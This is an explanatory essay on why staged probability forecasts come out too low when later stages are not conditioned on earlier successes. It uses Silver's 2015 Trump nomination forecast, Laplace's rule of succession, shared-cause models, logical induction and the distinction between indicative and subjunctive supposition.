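# How forecasts of remaining obstacles change when earlier prerequisites are assumed to be met

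## The question, and the forecast that made it well known

Forecasters often estimate the chance of an uncertain outcome by listing the things that have to go right first, giving each a probability, and multiplying the probabilities. Each item is a hurdle, or stage, and the product is a staged forecast. The method is common in drug development, oil exploration and guesses about new technology. A probability for the fifth hurdle has to assume that the first four have been cleared, and a world where that has happened may differ a good deal from the present one. It is harder than it seems to judge how much that difference should change the probability, and in which direction.

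The standard example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the website FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, his article "Trump's Six Stages of Doom" gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's explanatory page *Multiple stage fallacy* lists Silver's stages as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, by the statistician Peter Bruce, describes heightened scrutiny as the point when voters start to look hard at a candidate's strengths and weaknesses. In the endgame, party leaders might do everything they could to stop Trump. Silver gave him at best an even chance at each stage. Multiplying six even chances gives 0.5 to the sixth power, or 0.0156, which rounds to 2%.

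By March 2016, Trump had got through four of the six stages. On Silver's numbers, his chance of getting through the other two was 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Prices on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, implied a chance of about 75%.

The Arbital page dates the 75% to late March, but the figure seems to come from a Facebook post by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gave 74% and had drawn a published reply by 17 March. The date matters because prices moved a lot in those weeks. Good Authority's *Here’s what prediction markets think about the Wisconsin results* (2016) reports that the aggregator PredictWise had Trump at 80% on 16 March, 54% on 4 April and 50% after he lost the Wisconsin primary. On a single exchange, PredictIt, he fell from 67% to 44% in the week to 1 April, according to Athavaley's *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops* (2016).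 All of these figures are well above 25%, so the contrast holds, but by early April they were closer to double 25% than triple.

### Stand-alone and conditional probabilities

The stand-alone probability of a hurdle is the chance of clearing it, assuming nothing about the other hurdles. The conditional probability P(B|A) is the chance of B given that A, the condition, is true.

Suppose 100 people sit a written test and a practical test. Fifty pass the written test, fifty pass the practical, and forty pass both. The stand-alone probability of passing the practical is 50%. Of the fifty who pass the written test, forty also pass the practical, so the conditional probability is 80%. The share who pass both is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, or 40 people. Multiplying the two stand-alone probabilities gives 0.25, or only 25 people.

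By the chain rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A), and for three hurdles, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B). Stand-alone probabilities can replace the conditional ones only if the hurdles are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the probability of success at another. Dependence can make a conditional probability higher or lower than the stand-alone one. If only fifteen people had passed both tests, the conditional probability would have been 30%, below the stand-alone figure. Bruce likewise notes that success at one stage of a campaign can improve or reduce the odds at the next.

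In politics, clearing earlier stages usually raises a candidate's chance of clearing later ones. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, read Silver's forecast as treating the six stages like independent coin tosses. They objected that whatever helps a candidate win one stage also helps with the others, and that winning brings momentum. They also noted that all 17 original candidates faced some version of the same six stages, so the same reasoning would give each a 2% chance, for a total of only 34%, even though somebody had to win.

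The check is weaker than it looks because it works only against a forecaster who would treat all 17 candidates alike, and nobody thought they had equal chances. On the day of the first debate, Inkling Markets (2015) reported a combined probability of 93% for Jeb Bush, Marco Rubio and Scott Walker on its own market and 72% on PredictWise. In a field that uneven, another candidate could reasonably be given 2%. The objection that matters is the one about dependence, which does not rely on this check.

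### The diagnosis

Yudkowsky calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists many stages, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a falsely small answer. He had earlier called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together more probable than one of them alone, and he thought people who had learned to avoid it were easily impressed by a long multiplication. His post, now on the Effective Altruism Forum as *The multiple stage fallacy*, and the Arbital page that grew out of it explain the small answer in nearly the same way.

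The main charge is that people multiply stand-alone probabilities where the chain rule calls for conditional ones. On this account, Silver was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already beaten the field in the early states and a Republican electorate that had let him. Yudkowsky's "probably" is needed, because six identical figures of 50% could come from a forecaster who forgot to revise the later ones or from one who considered survival stage by stage and chose a round number each time. In the second case, Silver would have used the right kind of probability but given it the wrong value.

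Arbital and Yudkowsky argue that even people who know the numbers must be conditional will revise them too little when they only imagine the early successes, and would revise them further if they saw those successes happen. For example, watching Trump win New Hampshire changes a person's picture of the Republican Party much more than supposing that he has won it. Yudkowsky offers this as a guess ("Some sort of reverse hindsight bias or something?"), and the Trump case alone cannot confirm it.

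Silver's later numbers complicate the guess, because he was slow to revise after successes he had seen, and a failure of imagination can't account for that part of the gap. He went from 2% in August to "about 5 percent" in September, as Shenk noted in *Democracy's Revenge* (2016). In November he wrote that the odds were above zero but "(considerably) less than 20 percent", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: 'We basically got the Republican race wrong'*. In early January he was still at 12 or 13%, as Morris reported in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (2016). If one counts the first two stages as behind Trump by then, even chances at each of the four remaining stages would have given 6%, so Silver had raised his estimate for each stage, but only to about 60%. Within a couple of weeks Betfair's customers had Trump at 34% and favourite for the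 first time, according to The Week's *Donald Trump is now the betting markets' favorite to win the GOP nomination*.

A staged forecast can also miss alternative routes, because it treats every stage as compulsory when some are not. The Arbital page counts this against Silver, since Trump won so many delegates that the convention fight of the "Endgame" never took place. Yudkowsky's original post, however, says that overlooked routes did not play a critical role in this forecast. The spring betting prices show how to account for a stage that can be bypassed. A candidate with a majority of delegates wins on the convention's first ballot. If no one has a majority, the convention votes again and many delegates may switch. On 17 April, HuffPost (2016) reported that bettors gave Trump a 50% chance of winning on the first ballot and about a 25% chance of winning if there was a second. His total chance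 was therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 62%. A forecaster who treated a first-ballot majority as compulsory would have given him only 50%.

People also prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale, and over many stages this preference causes large errors. Yudkowsky observed that a 74% chance of passing both remaining stages requires something like 90% for one and 80% for the other, and that a forecaster who wrote down such numbers in advance would have sounded overconfident. Raising each of Silver's six figures from 50% to about 71% raises the product from 1.6% to 12.5%. In the first week of August 2015, the betting site Bovada had Trump at 7/1, according to The Washington Times (2015), which also implies a 12.5% chance before adjusting for the bookmaker's margin. The gap between Silver's forecast and those odds is therefore the same as the gap between giving a typical stage a 50%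 chance and giving it a 71% chance, which few people can feel when they consider one stage by itself.

Finally, a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages. Bruce called Silver's choice of six arbitrary. At 50% per stage, four stages would have given 6% and seven would have given less than 1%. If the conditional probabilities are correct, the number of stages doesn't affect the result. A 50% stage split into two equal parts becomes two stages at about 71% each, and their product is still 50%. Adding stages distorts the forecast only when people also pull their estimates towards the middle, and so give each part 50% instead of 71%.

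### The multiplication itself

None of this invalidates the chain rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), and holds for any number of events, however they depend on one another. A staged forecast that comes out too low must therefore contain a wrong number or treat an optional stage as required. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" is slightly unfortunate because it can lead people to dismiss a forecast just for having stages.

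Yudkowsky draws a similar conclusion. He calls staged forecasting "a doomed methodology" and recommends that nobody use it, arguing that even Silver could not use it successfully. His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, which freezes people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them, would work for him. Kaufman replied on his blog, as jefftk in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), that all of his numbers were conditional on nothing earlier having gone wrong. For instance, his figure for his cryonics organisation going out of business covered only the worlds in which society had not collapsed first. He had also made the kind of revision the chain rule requires when he rated it unlikely that running a simulation of him would be too expensive, because a world that got that far would very probably have cheap and powerful computers.

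He conceded that his first version had included so many categories of "other" that his chance of failing for other reasons came to 75%, which is a clear example of the drift to the middle. He also agreed that it is very hard to reason as if one had really seen three surprising successes, and called this a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. A commenter under the repost of Yudkowsky's essay explained why it is so hard. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would have to be an explanation, such as cryonics having become large and successful, and that would also improve the odds of nearly every later step. Most people can't carry such explanations through some thirty separate estimates.

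Kaufman still thought the approach was a good one in general. He said that businesses routinely estimate what share of people will end up buying something by estimating the share who get through each step, and that these estimates do much better than a single guess at the final figure. The example is fair, but the method probably works there because a business can observe how many of the people who reached the third step went on to the fourth, so the rates it collects are already conditional. Silver had no such data on candidates who had survived four of his "stages of doom", so he had to imagine Trump in that position to estimate his chances at the fifth.

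A low total probability is also compatible with a high conditional probability for the late stages. The Arbital page grants that Silver may have been right to give Trump a small chance in advance, and it faults him only for what his numbers implied about the last two stages. Suppose that 2% was the correct total and that 75% was the right figure for the last two stages given the first four. Then the probability of passing the first four was 0.02 / 0.75, or about 2.7%, which is an average of about 40% per stage. Somebody who held those views in August 2015 would have published the same 2% as Silver, and their figure for the last two stages would still have been reasonable in March.

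### Silver's review of his forecasts

On 18 May 2016, Silver published a long review titled "How I Acted Like a Pundit and Screwed Up on Donald Trump". Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump* quotes him as writing, "We didn't just get unlucky," and "We made a big mistake, along with a couple of marginal ones." The big mistake was publishing without a statistical model. The early figures were "educated guesses", and Morris reports that Silver regretted writing them as percentages, which made them look more precise than they were. He had too little data to build a model, because the present nomination process dates only from 1972 and the data since then are patchy.

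Silver also offered a revised estimate of 10 to 12%. Six or eight earlier candidates seemed comparable to Trump, and all had lost. A forecaster who takes 0 out of 8 at face value ends up near zero. One who starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, then observes n failures and no successes, arrives at 1/(n + 2), which is 12.5% for six failures and 10% for eight. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Sam Wang (2016), a neuroscientist who ran a rival forecasting site, called the revision high enough to reduce embarrassment and low enough to keep credibility. He doubted that anyone would have read about it had Trump lost. One of his readers pointed out that a forecaster might equally have started from one in sixteen, roughly an average candidate's share, and ended near the original estimate.

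The revised number comes from counting precedents and does not use the stages. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam complained that Silver had attributed his failure to political factors and the difficulty of the problem without saying why the six-stage calculation was unsound. Silver came closer to explaining this a year later, in an interview for Harvard Gazette's *The puzzle in politics and polling* (2017). He said he could not really blame anyone for doubting Trump in June 2015, but that he and many others were still doubting in November, after Trump "had survived a lot of trials and tribulations", and should have adjusted sooner. That adjustment applies the chain rule's requirement, that later probabilities be conditional on earlier successes, to events that have already happened.

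### What one forecast can show

Events with a 2% chance happen about one time in fifty, so Trump's nomination does not prove that 2% was the wrong number. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) argues that people have to judge a statistical analysis before they see the outcome, so the outcome can be only part of the judgment. Trump's nomination was six times as probable under a forecast of 12% as under one of 2%, so it should multiply the odds in favour of the higher figure by six. Someone who had thought the lower figure ten times as credible would still prefer it afterwards, by ten to six. A better test would use many forecasts and check their calibration, meaning whether events given a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time. Even that is difficult for presidential elections, as Gelman, Hullman and colleagues stress in *Information,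 incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (2020).

The comparison with the March prices is better evidence than the nomination itself, because it sets one probability against another. But traders in March knew much more than that Trump had passed four stages. They also knew his margins and which rivals had dropped out. The figure Silver should have had in mind in August is an average over all the ways Trump might have passed those stages, including narrowly and against a strong opponent. Trump had passed the same four stages both on 16 March, when he stood at 80%, and in the first days of April, when PredictIt had him at 44%. The market prices don't show what the true average was. It could lie anywhere in that range or somewhat outside it, though a figure as low as 25% would be surprising.

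People know this forecast because it failed. Staged forecasts that gave other outsiders a 2% chance have not become standard examples when those outsiders lost. Kaufman remarked that Yudkowsky had condemned the method based on two cases, and asked for many more, including ones where it had worked.

Silver's own experience shows the risk of learning too much from one case. During the previous Republican contest, he criticised experts for dismissing Herman Cain and wrote that experts usually err by being overconfident. Cain dropped out a month later. By Silver's account in the Business Insider report, he "over-learned" the lesson and became an overconfident expert himself when Trump ran. He warned that commentators might now make the opposite mistake and overestimate the chances of the next candidate like Trump because Trump had won.

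## How success on earlier hurdles raises the odds on later ones

The hurdles on the way to an outcome usually depend on some of the same factors. A weak opponent, a rich backer or a sound idea makes several hurdles easier at once, and forecasters rarely know beforehand how favourable these factors are. Clearing an early hurdle is evidence that they are favourable, which raises the odds of clearing later hurdles.

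In the most extreme case, success on the first hurdle guarantees success on all the others. Suppose the jelly beans in a jar are all red, all green or all blue, with equal probability. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is 1/3, because if the first bean is blue, the rest must be too. Multiplying 1/3 by itself 100 times would give about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which is wrong because it treats the draws as independent.

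Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes a real case in which a paediatrician wrongly treated two crib deaths in the Clark family as independent. He put the chance of one crib death at 1 in 8,500 and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. But crib deaths tend to run in families, perhaps because of shared genes or a shared environment. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all crib deaths happen in 1% of families. The risk in those families is then 50 times the average, or 1 in 170. A family that has lost one baby has a 50% chance of belonging to this group, so its chance of losing a second is about half of 1 in 170, or 1 in 340. The chance of two deaths is then about 1 in 2.9 million, 25 times the paediatrician's figure.

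### Six stages at 50% each

The same reasoning applies to successes. Suppose 1,000 business ventures face a series of hurdles. Half are sound and have an 80% chance of clearing each hurdle, while the other half are unsound and have a 20% chance. Nobody can tell them apart at the start, so the stand-alone probability of clearing any given hurdle is 50%. At the first hurdle, 400 sound ventures and 100 unsound ones get through. At the second, 320 sound and 20 unsound ventures get through, or 68% of the 500 that reached it. At the third, 256 and 4 get through, or 76% of the remaining 340.

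The success rate rose because the unsound ventures dropped out, not because any venture improved. A forecaster estimating the probability of clearing the third hurdle should therefore consider only the 340 of the original 1,000 ventures that reach it.

Most forecasters have more than two possibilities in mind. Suppose every hurdle has the same unknown chance p of being cleared, and every value of p between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at the start. The average value of p is 1/2, so each hurdle again has a stand-alone probability of 50%. For any particular p, the chance of clearing n hurdles in a row is pⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of p. The chance of clearing n + 1 in a row is likewise 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second average by the first gives the probability of clearing the next hurdle after n successes, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

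This is a case of the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. Zabell (1989) gives the general form, in which the probability of success on the next trial, after r successes in m trials, is (r + 1)/(m + 2). Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt, in *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, use a possibly unfair coin to explain its two assumptions. Each toss must have the same unknown chance of heads, independently of the other tosses, and all values of that chance must seem equally likely beforehand. The earlier calculation from Trump's failed precedents applied the same rule to failures.

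With six stages, the probabilities of clearing each one, given success at all the earlier ones, are 50%, 67%, 75%, 80%, 83% and 86%. The probability of clearing all six is their product, 1/7, or 14%. Multiplying the six stand-alone probabilities gives 1/64, or 1.6%, so a forecaster who ignores the shared cause gets about one-ninth of the correct probability. If the first four stages are assumed to succeed, the probability of clearing the last two is 5/6 × 6/7 = 5/7, or 71%, compared with 25% using the stand-alone probabilities.

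### How unsure the forecaster was at the start

Treating every value of p as equally likely implies knowing almost nothing about how hard the hurdles are, and many forecasters know more. Statisticians often describe such beliefs with a Beta(a, a) distribution, which is centred on 1/2 and gets narrower as a increases. When a is 1, the distribution is flat, so every value is equally likely. When a is 2, it matches the beliefs of someone who started with the flat distribution and then saw one success and one failure, and when a is 10, nine of each.

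After n further successes, the observer has seen a − 1 + n successes in 2a − 2 + n trials, including the earlier observations. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of (a + n)/(2a + n) for another success. For example, with a = 10 and four further successes, the probability is 14/24, or 58%. The table gives the results for six stages.

| Belief about p | 90% range for p | First four stages | All six stages | Last two, given the first four |
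|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1/2 | 1% to 99% | 27% | 23% | 83% |
| a = 1 | 5% to 95% | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| a = 2 | 14% to 86% | 14% | 8.3% | 58% |
| a = 10 | 32% to 68% | 8.1% | 2.8% | 35% |
| p known to be 50% | 50% | 6.3% | 1.6% | 25% |

Five forecasters with these five beliefs would all give any single stage a 50% chance. You can't tell from that figure alone how much each should revise it after an earlier success, because the revision depends on how sure they were that 50% was right.

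If two hurdles A and B share an unknown p, P(B|A) equals the average of p plus the ratio of its variance to that average, whatever the shape of the forecaster's beliefs. The variance measures how widely the possible values spread around the average. The flat distribution has a variance of 1/12, which gives 1/2 + 1/6, or 67%. With a = 10, the variance is 1/84 and the result is only 52%. Because a variance can't be negative, success on A never lowers the probability of success on B. It leaves that probability unchanged only when the forecaster already knows p.

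Success at a hurdle that looked hard should raise a forecaster's estimate for the next one more than success at a hurdle that looked like an even bet. Laplace's rule starts from a flat distribution, which is equivalent to having already seen one success and one failure. A starting estimate of 10% with the same weight is equivalent to 0.2 successes and 1.8 failures. One success then raises the probability of the next from 10% to 1.2/3, or 40%, compared with a rise from 50% to 67% under Laplace's rule.

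The forecast also depends on how the forecaster's initial beliefs are distributed. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, discuss an awkward consequence of Laplace's rule: it gives no chance that a run of successes will continue forever, however long the run has been. Haldane, a British scientist, proposed an alternative in 1932 that allows for this. Similarly, a forecaster might assign a 25% probability that a candidate is certain to pass every stage and a 25% probability that it is certain to fail every stage, then spread the remaining 50% evenly over success rates between 0 and 100%. Each stage still has a stand-alone probability of 50%, but after four successes, the probability of passing both of the last two stages is 92%.

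The figure of 71% for a = 1 is close to the 75% that prediction markets gave Trump once he had passed four of Silver's six stages. This proves nothing, because nobody had a reason in August 2015 to prefer a = 1 to 0.8, which would have matched the market price almost exactly, or to 2, which would have missed by 17 points. Someone who chooses a afterwards can match any price between 25% and 100%. The stages of a campaign also differ from one another, so no single p describes them all.

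Laplace used the rule to calculate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow, but added that anyone who understood what regulates the days and seasons would be far more confident. Zabell also calls Laplace's scheme unsatisfactory for some kinds of reasoning from past cases to future ones. A forecaster who knows how a particular hurdle works should use that knowledge, since the table is only a guide to how far a shared cause can change the answer.

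### No revision, or a downward one

If the hurdles are independent and the forecaster knows how difficult they are, earlier successes should not change the odds on later ones. If a coin known to be fair lands heads four times in a row, the chance of two more heads is still 25%.

Success on earlier hurdles justifies raising the odds on later ones only if the forecaster is uncertain about something the hurdles share. Suppose a plan depends on a court ruling, a good harvest and a chemical reaction, and the forecaster has no idea how any of them will turn out. A favourable ruling would still give no reason to change the odds of a good harvest. With six hurdles as unrelated as these, each with a 50% chance of success, clearing four would leave a 25% chance of clearing both of the last two.

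A forecaster may not know whether the hurdles have a common cause. Suppose one assigns 50% to the six hurdles sharing a single success probability p, with a flat distribution, and 50% to their being unrelated even chances. Four successes have a probability of 1/5 if p is shared and 1/16 if it isn't, so seeing them should raise the probability of a shared cause from 50% to 76%. The chance of clearing both remaining hurdles is then 60%, compared with 71% if the cause is certainly shared and 25% if the hurdles are certainly unrelated. A forecaster who only suspects a shared cause should therefore still make most of the revision from 25% to 71%.

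Clearing a hurdle that almost every venture clears does little to raise the odds on later ones. If 99% of the sound ventures and 97% of the unsound ones had cleared the first hurdle in the earlier example, the share of sound ventures among the survivors would have been 50.5%, up from 50%. Even clearing several such hurdles in a row would barely change the odds of clearing a hard one.

An upward revision after success also commits the forecaster to a downward one after failure. The stand-alone probability of B is an average of its probabilities with and without A:

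P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A)

If P(B|A) is above P(B), then P(B|not A) has to be below it. With the flat distribution, success at one hurdle raises the probability of the next to 67% and failure lowers it to 33%, which averages out at 50%. Someone who would go up to 67% after a success but stay at 50% after a failure has an average of 58%, which contradicts their original 50%. In many staged forecasts, P(B|not A) doesn't matter because one failure ends the process. But a primary candidate who loses Iowa can still win New Hampshire, so asking how much a loss in Iowa would lower the New Hampshire forecast is a good way to check how much a win should raise it.

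When hurdles compete for the same money or time, clearing one can lower the odds of clearing the others. Suppose a legislature has six bills before it but time to pass only three, which it chooses by lot. Each bill starts with a 50% chance of passing. Once one has passed, two places remain for the other five, so each of those has a 40% chance. After a second passes, each remaining bill has a 25% chance, and after a third passes, the rest have no chance. Multiplying the six initial probabilities gives a 1.6% chance that all six pass, but the true chance is zero.

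Shared causes and competition for resources often affect the same hurdles. When a small company proves that its product works, that suggests it has good engineers, who will also be useful later. But it may have spent most of its cash on the proof and have little left for getting the product approved and sold. The algebra can't show which effect is larger, so a forecaster has to know something about the company's budget.

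### Surprise as evidence against the forecaster's model

Estimates for six physically unrelated hurdles can still be linked because the same person makes them. If that person's general picture of the world is too pessimistic, all six estimates of success are likely to be too low, and success at the first few hurdles is a sign that the remaining estimates are too low as well. Arbital hints at this when it asks how far people would need to update their model if they "were already that surprised".

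The LessWrong post *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that people nearly always underestimate how closely the stages are correlated, because they use the same rules of thumb to judge several of them. In one of its examples, about AI forecasts, someone who believes that strong incentives usually overcome caution will give a high probability both to people building advanced AI and to their deploying it in risky ways. Someone who doubts this will give lower probabilities to both. When asked to assume that people do build it, the doubter can easily accept that one fact without revising the general belief that made it seem unlikely.

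According to the post, people often work out a staged forecast because somebody else has given a much higher probability. Each success is then evidence against their own model and for the other person's. The author compares this to a trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, on Walmart on Tuesday and on Pfizer on Wednesday. On Thursday, the trader will be much more hesitant to bet against the market on Boeing, even if the reasons for the four trades were unrelated. The three losses make it more likely that the market values companies better than the trader does, even though the trader has learned nothing from them about how to value Boeing.

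A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a forecaster gives each of six stages a 50% chance of success, a rival gives each 90%, and the forecaster initially gives the rival's model a 10% chance of being right. The probability that the first four stages all succeed is 66% under the rival's model and 6.3% under the forecaster's. After seeing those four successes, the forecaster should raise the chance that the rival is right to 54%. The probability that the last two stages both succeed is then 55%, compared with 25% under the forecaster's own model. Mathematically, which of the two people understands the subject is another unknown shared cause.

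The revision is awkward because the forecaster may not know why the rival was right. The post points out that one can learn to defer to someone whose predictions keep coming true without learning to think as they do. In a staged forecast, the forecaster also has to defer based on successes that haven't happened yet.

How much weight to give the rival's forecasts depends on the rival's record in other cases. Three losing trades are weak evidence by themselves, since a trader with an even chance on each trade would lose three in a row one time in eight. The trader has good reason to hesitate on Thursday mainly because the market was already hard to beat before Monday. A commentator who predicts success for every candidate will also have been right about Trump four times, but deserves much less credit. If dozens of commentators made predictions, one of them may well have got all four stages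 right by luck.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* reports only 75% confidence that its claims are largely correct, and says its author had not seen good evidence that staged forecasts come out too low in practice. The post gives a reason to expect staged forecasts to be too low, but it doesn't measure the size of the error.

### A theorem about trusting a reliable source

The post also offers a mathematical proof that an ideal reasoner would learn to trust a source in this way. The proof relies on *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which studies how to give probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices change daily while a slow process works through the proofs. The prices form a logical inductor if no trading strategy that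 a computer can run efficiently could make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose a simple program prints one provable statement a day, forever, and the proofs get longer and longer. A logical inductor will eventually give each new statement a probability close to 1 on the day it appears, long before its proof is finished. If it didn't, a trader could keep buying the underpriced shares and make money forever. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan often produced results without rigorous proofs, and once Hardy had verified enough of them, he could begin to trust later ones he could not yet check.

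Another theorem in the same paper shows that if a logical inductor assumes a list of statements one after another, its conditional probabilities also form a logical inductor, which treats every statement on the list as proved. The post combines the two theorems to show that, as n grows, the probability of statement n + 1, given that statements 1 to n are all true, approaches 1. The statements only have to be consistent with one another and with what the reasoner already accepts. They needn't imply one another, and each may have looked improbable by itself.

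The proof is sound, but it doesn't constrain forecasts about six stages, because it concerns what happens eventually in an infinite sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can change a logical inductor's probabilities on any finite number of days and still have a logical inductor. They give the example of setting every probability to zero on the 23rd day. A reasoner who cut the chances of the last two stages to 1% after four successes could therefore still satisfy the theorem.

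The theory also sets no deadline for the probabilities to become sensible, and the paper proves that no computable rule could set one for every provable statement. Early on, even the conditional probabilities may be nonsense. In the paper's example, a reasoner on day 17 gives a probability of 0.12 to two statements together and 0.01 to one of them alone. Dividing the first number by the second gives a conditional probability of 1,200%, which the definition caps at 100%. The paper describes its algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

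The formula for a shared p, (a + n)/(2a + n), also approaches 1 as successes accumulate, whatever the value of a. Reaching 90% for the next hurdle takes eight successes if a is 1, 80 if a is 10, and 8,000 if a is 1,000. After four successes, the three forecasters put the probability of clearing the fifth hurdle at 83%, 58% and 50.1%. All three will eventually become confident if the successes continue, but that doesn't help to choose between their forecasts for the fifth hurdle. That choice depends on what the hurdles have in common and how well the forecaster understood them beforehand.

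Another example in *Logical Induction* is more useful for short sequences, and it gives a reason not to revise too far. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of statements that come in ever larger clusters. The statements in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on whether one very distant digit of pi is even. A reasoner who can't calculate the digit is right to give each statement a 50% probability. If a cluster of a billion statements turns out to be true, the reasoner will seem to have been badly wrong a billion times, although only one digit was a surprise.

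Someone who treated the six stages as independent even chances gave four successes a probability of 6%, and should start to doubt that model when they happen. With a flat distribution, chosen because the stages might share a cause, the probability was 20%, so the successes give much less reason to doubt the model. Its forecast for the last two stages has already risen from 33% to 71% because of the four successes. Raising it again because they were surprising would count the same evidence twice.

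## Why it matters how the prerequisite came to be met

A forecaster told to "assume that hurdle A has fallen" can interpret this in two ways. It can mean that A fell through whatever usually brings such hurdles down, or that someone intervened from outside to remove A and would have done so whatever the circumstances. The forecaster's probability for the next hurdle can be very different under the two interpretations.

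Suppose that progress in some field is equally likely to be fast or slow. Two hurdles, A and B, each have a 0.9 chance of being cleared if progress is fast and a 0.1 chance if it is slow, and clearing one does not make the other easier. Without assuming that either is cleared, the chance of clearing each is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%.

We can picture 1,000 possible worlds, 500 fast and 500 slow. A falls in 450 of the fast worlds and 50 of the slow ones. A forecaster who learns that A has fallen can rule out the other 500 worlds, and 90% of those left are fast. B falls in 405 of the 450 remaining fast worlds and 5 of the 50 remaining slow ones, so the chance that B falls, given that A has, is 410 out of 500, or 82%.

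If someone intervenes to clear A, it is cleared in all 1,000 worlds, so the forecaster can't rule any of them out, and half are still slow. B is cleared in 450 fast worlds and 50 slow ones, so its probability stays at 50%. This probability is usually written P(B|do(A)) to distinguish it from P(B|A).

The same thing would happen with the two tests described earlier. Of the candidates who passed the written test, 80% also passed the practical. But if the examiners had given all 100 candidates a pass in the written test, only 50 would have passed the practical, as before.

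A staged forecast needs the first reading. Both hurdles are cleared in 410 of the 1,000 worlds, and the chain rule gives that answer only with the observational figure: 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. The figure for an intervention gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same result as ignoring the dependence. Yudkowsky's instruction, which Kaufman quoted in his reply, was to assume "that the world was such that every prior stage went through". Someone who imagines the earlier successes as imposed from outside has assumed that they happened, but not that the world was such as to produce them. With six hurdles like A and B, the chance of clearing the last two after clearing the first four is 81%. A forecaster who imagined the first four successes as imposed from outside could honestly report having conditioned on all of them, but would still think slow progress as likely as fast, and so would give a chance of 0.5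 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 41%.

### Indicative and subjunctive supposition

Philosophers draw nearly the same distinction using grammar. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) describes supposing something in the indicative mood as adopting the opinions one would have after learning it, and supposing it in the subjunctive as asking how things would be if a "local miracle" or "ideal intervention" had made it true. Its example comes from the philosopher Ernest Adams. In the indicative, if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, then someone else did, since nobody doubts that Kennedy was shot. In the subjunctive, if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed.

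*A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) uses a more everyday case. Alice works in an office, and a friend tells her that the fire alarm has gone off. She should think a fire somewhat more likely and expect an evacuation. If the friend tells her that a malfunction set the alarm off, she should still expect an evacuation, but she has no new reason to believe there is a fire. The first case illustrates indicative supposition, and the second illustrates subjunctive supposition. Gebharter and colleagues assume that 0.5% of such buildings are on fire, that the alarm detects 98% of fires, and that it goes off 15% of the time when there is no fire. These assumptions give the following probabilities.

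| | Before | Alarm observed | Alarm set off from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.5% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| Building is hot | 5.5% | 8.0% | 5.5% |
| Colleague hears the alarm | 15.5% | 95% | 95% |
| Evacuation | 16% | 98% | 98% |

The two readings imply the same consequences of the alarm but differ on its causes and on whatever else those causes produce. Hurdle B is like heat in the building. The alarm doesn't warm the building, but a fire would cause both. Many real hurdles are partly like the heat and partly like the evacuation, because solving one problem can also help directly with the next. Intervening to clear A then raises the probability that B is cleared somewhat, though usually by less than learning that A was cleared without intervention.

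Eva and colleagues pair each kind of supposition with a rule for changing probabilities. For the indicative, the rule is ordinary conditional probability, which discards the worlds where the condition is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest. They trace this reading to Thomas Bayes, who in 1763 described the probability of two events as the probability of the first combined with that of the second "on the supposition the first happens". For the subjunctive, they use imaging, a rule from the philosopher David Lewis that moves the probability of each world where the condition is false to the most similar world where it is true.

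In the fast and slow example, hurdle A is not cleared in 50 fast worlds and 450 slow ones. For each of these, the most similar world where A is cleared has the same pace of progress and the same result for B. B is cleared in 45 of the 50 fast worlds and 45 of the 450 slow ones. Adding those 90 worlds to the 410 where both hurdles were cleared anyway gives 500 out of 1,000, so the probability under imaging is 50%, the same as under the intervention.

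The answer depends on which world counts as most similar. Someone who thinks a slow world where A has been overcome is so odd that a fast world is closer would get a higher figure for B. Gebharter and colleagues argue that imaging needs a causal account to settle such choices. In their version, a subjunctive supposition cuts the condition off from its usual causes but lets all its effects change in response.

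Grammar doesn't reliably show which kind of supposition a speaker has in mind. Gebharter and colleagues mention the remark that the King would have been in his castle if the flag had been flying. The mood is subjunctive, but the speaker is treating the flag as evidence of the King's presence, since raising a flag wouldn't bring him home. So someone writing a forecasting question can't make the meaning clear just by choosing between "if it happens" and "if it were to happen".

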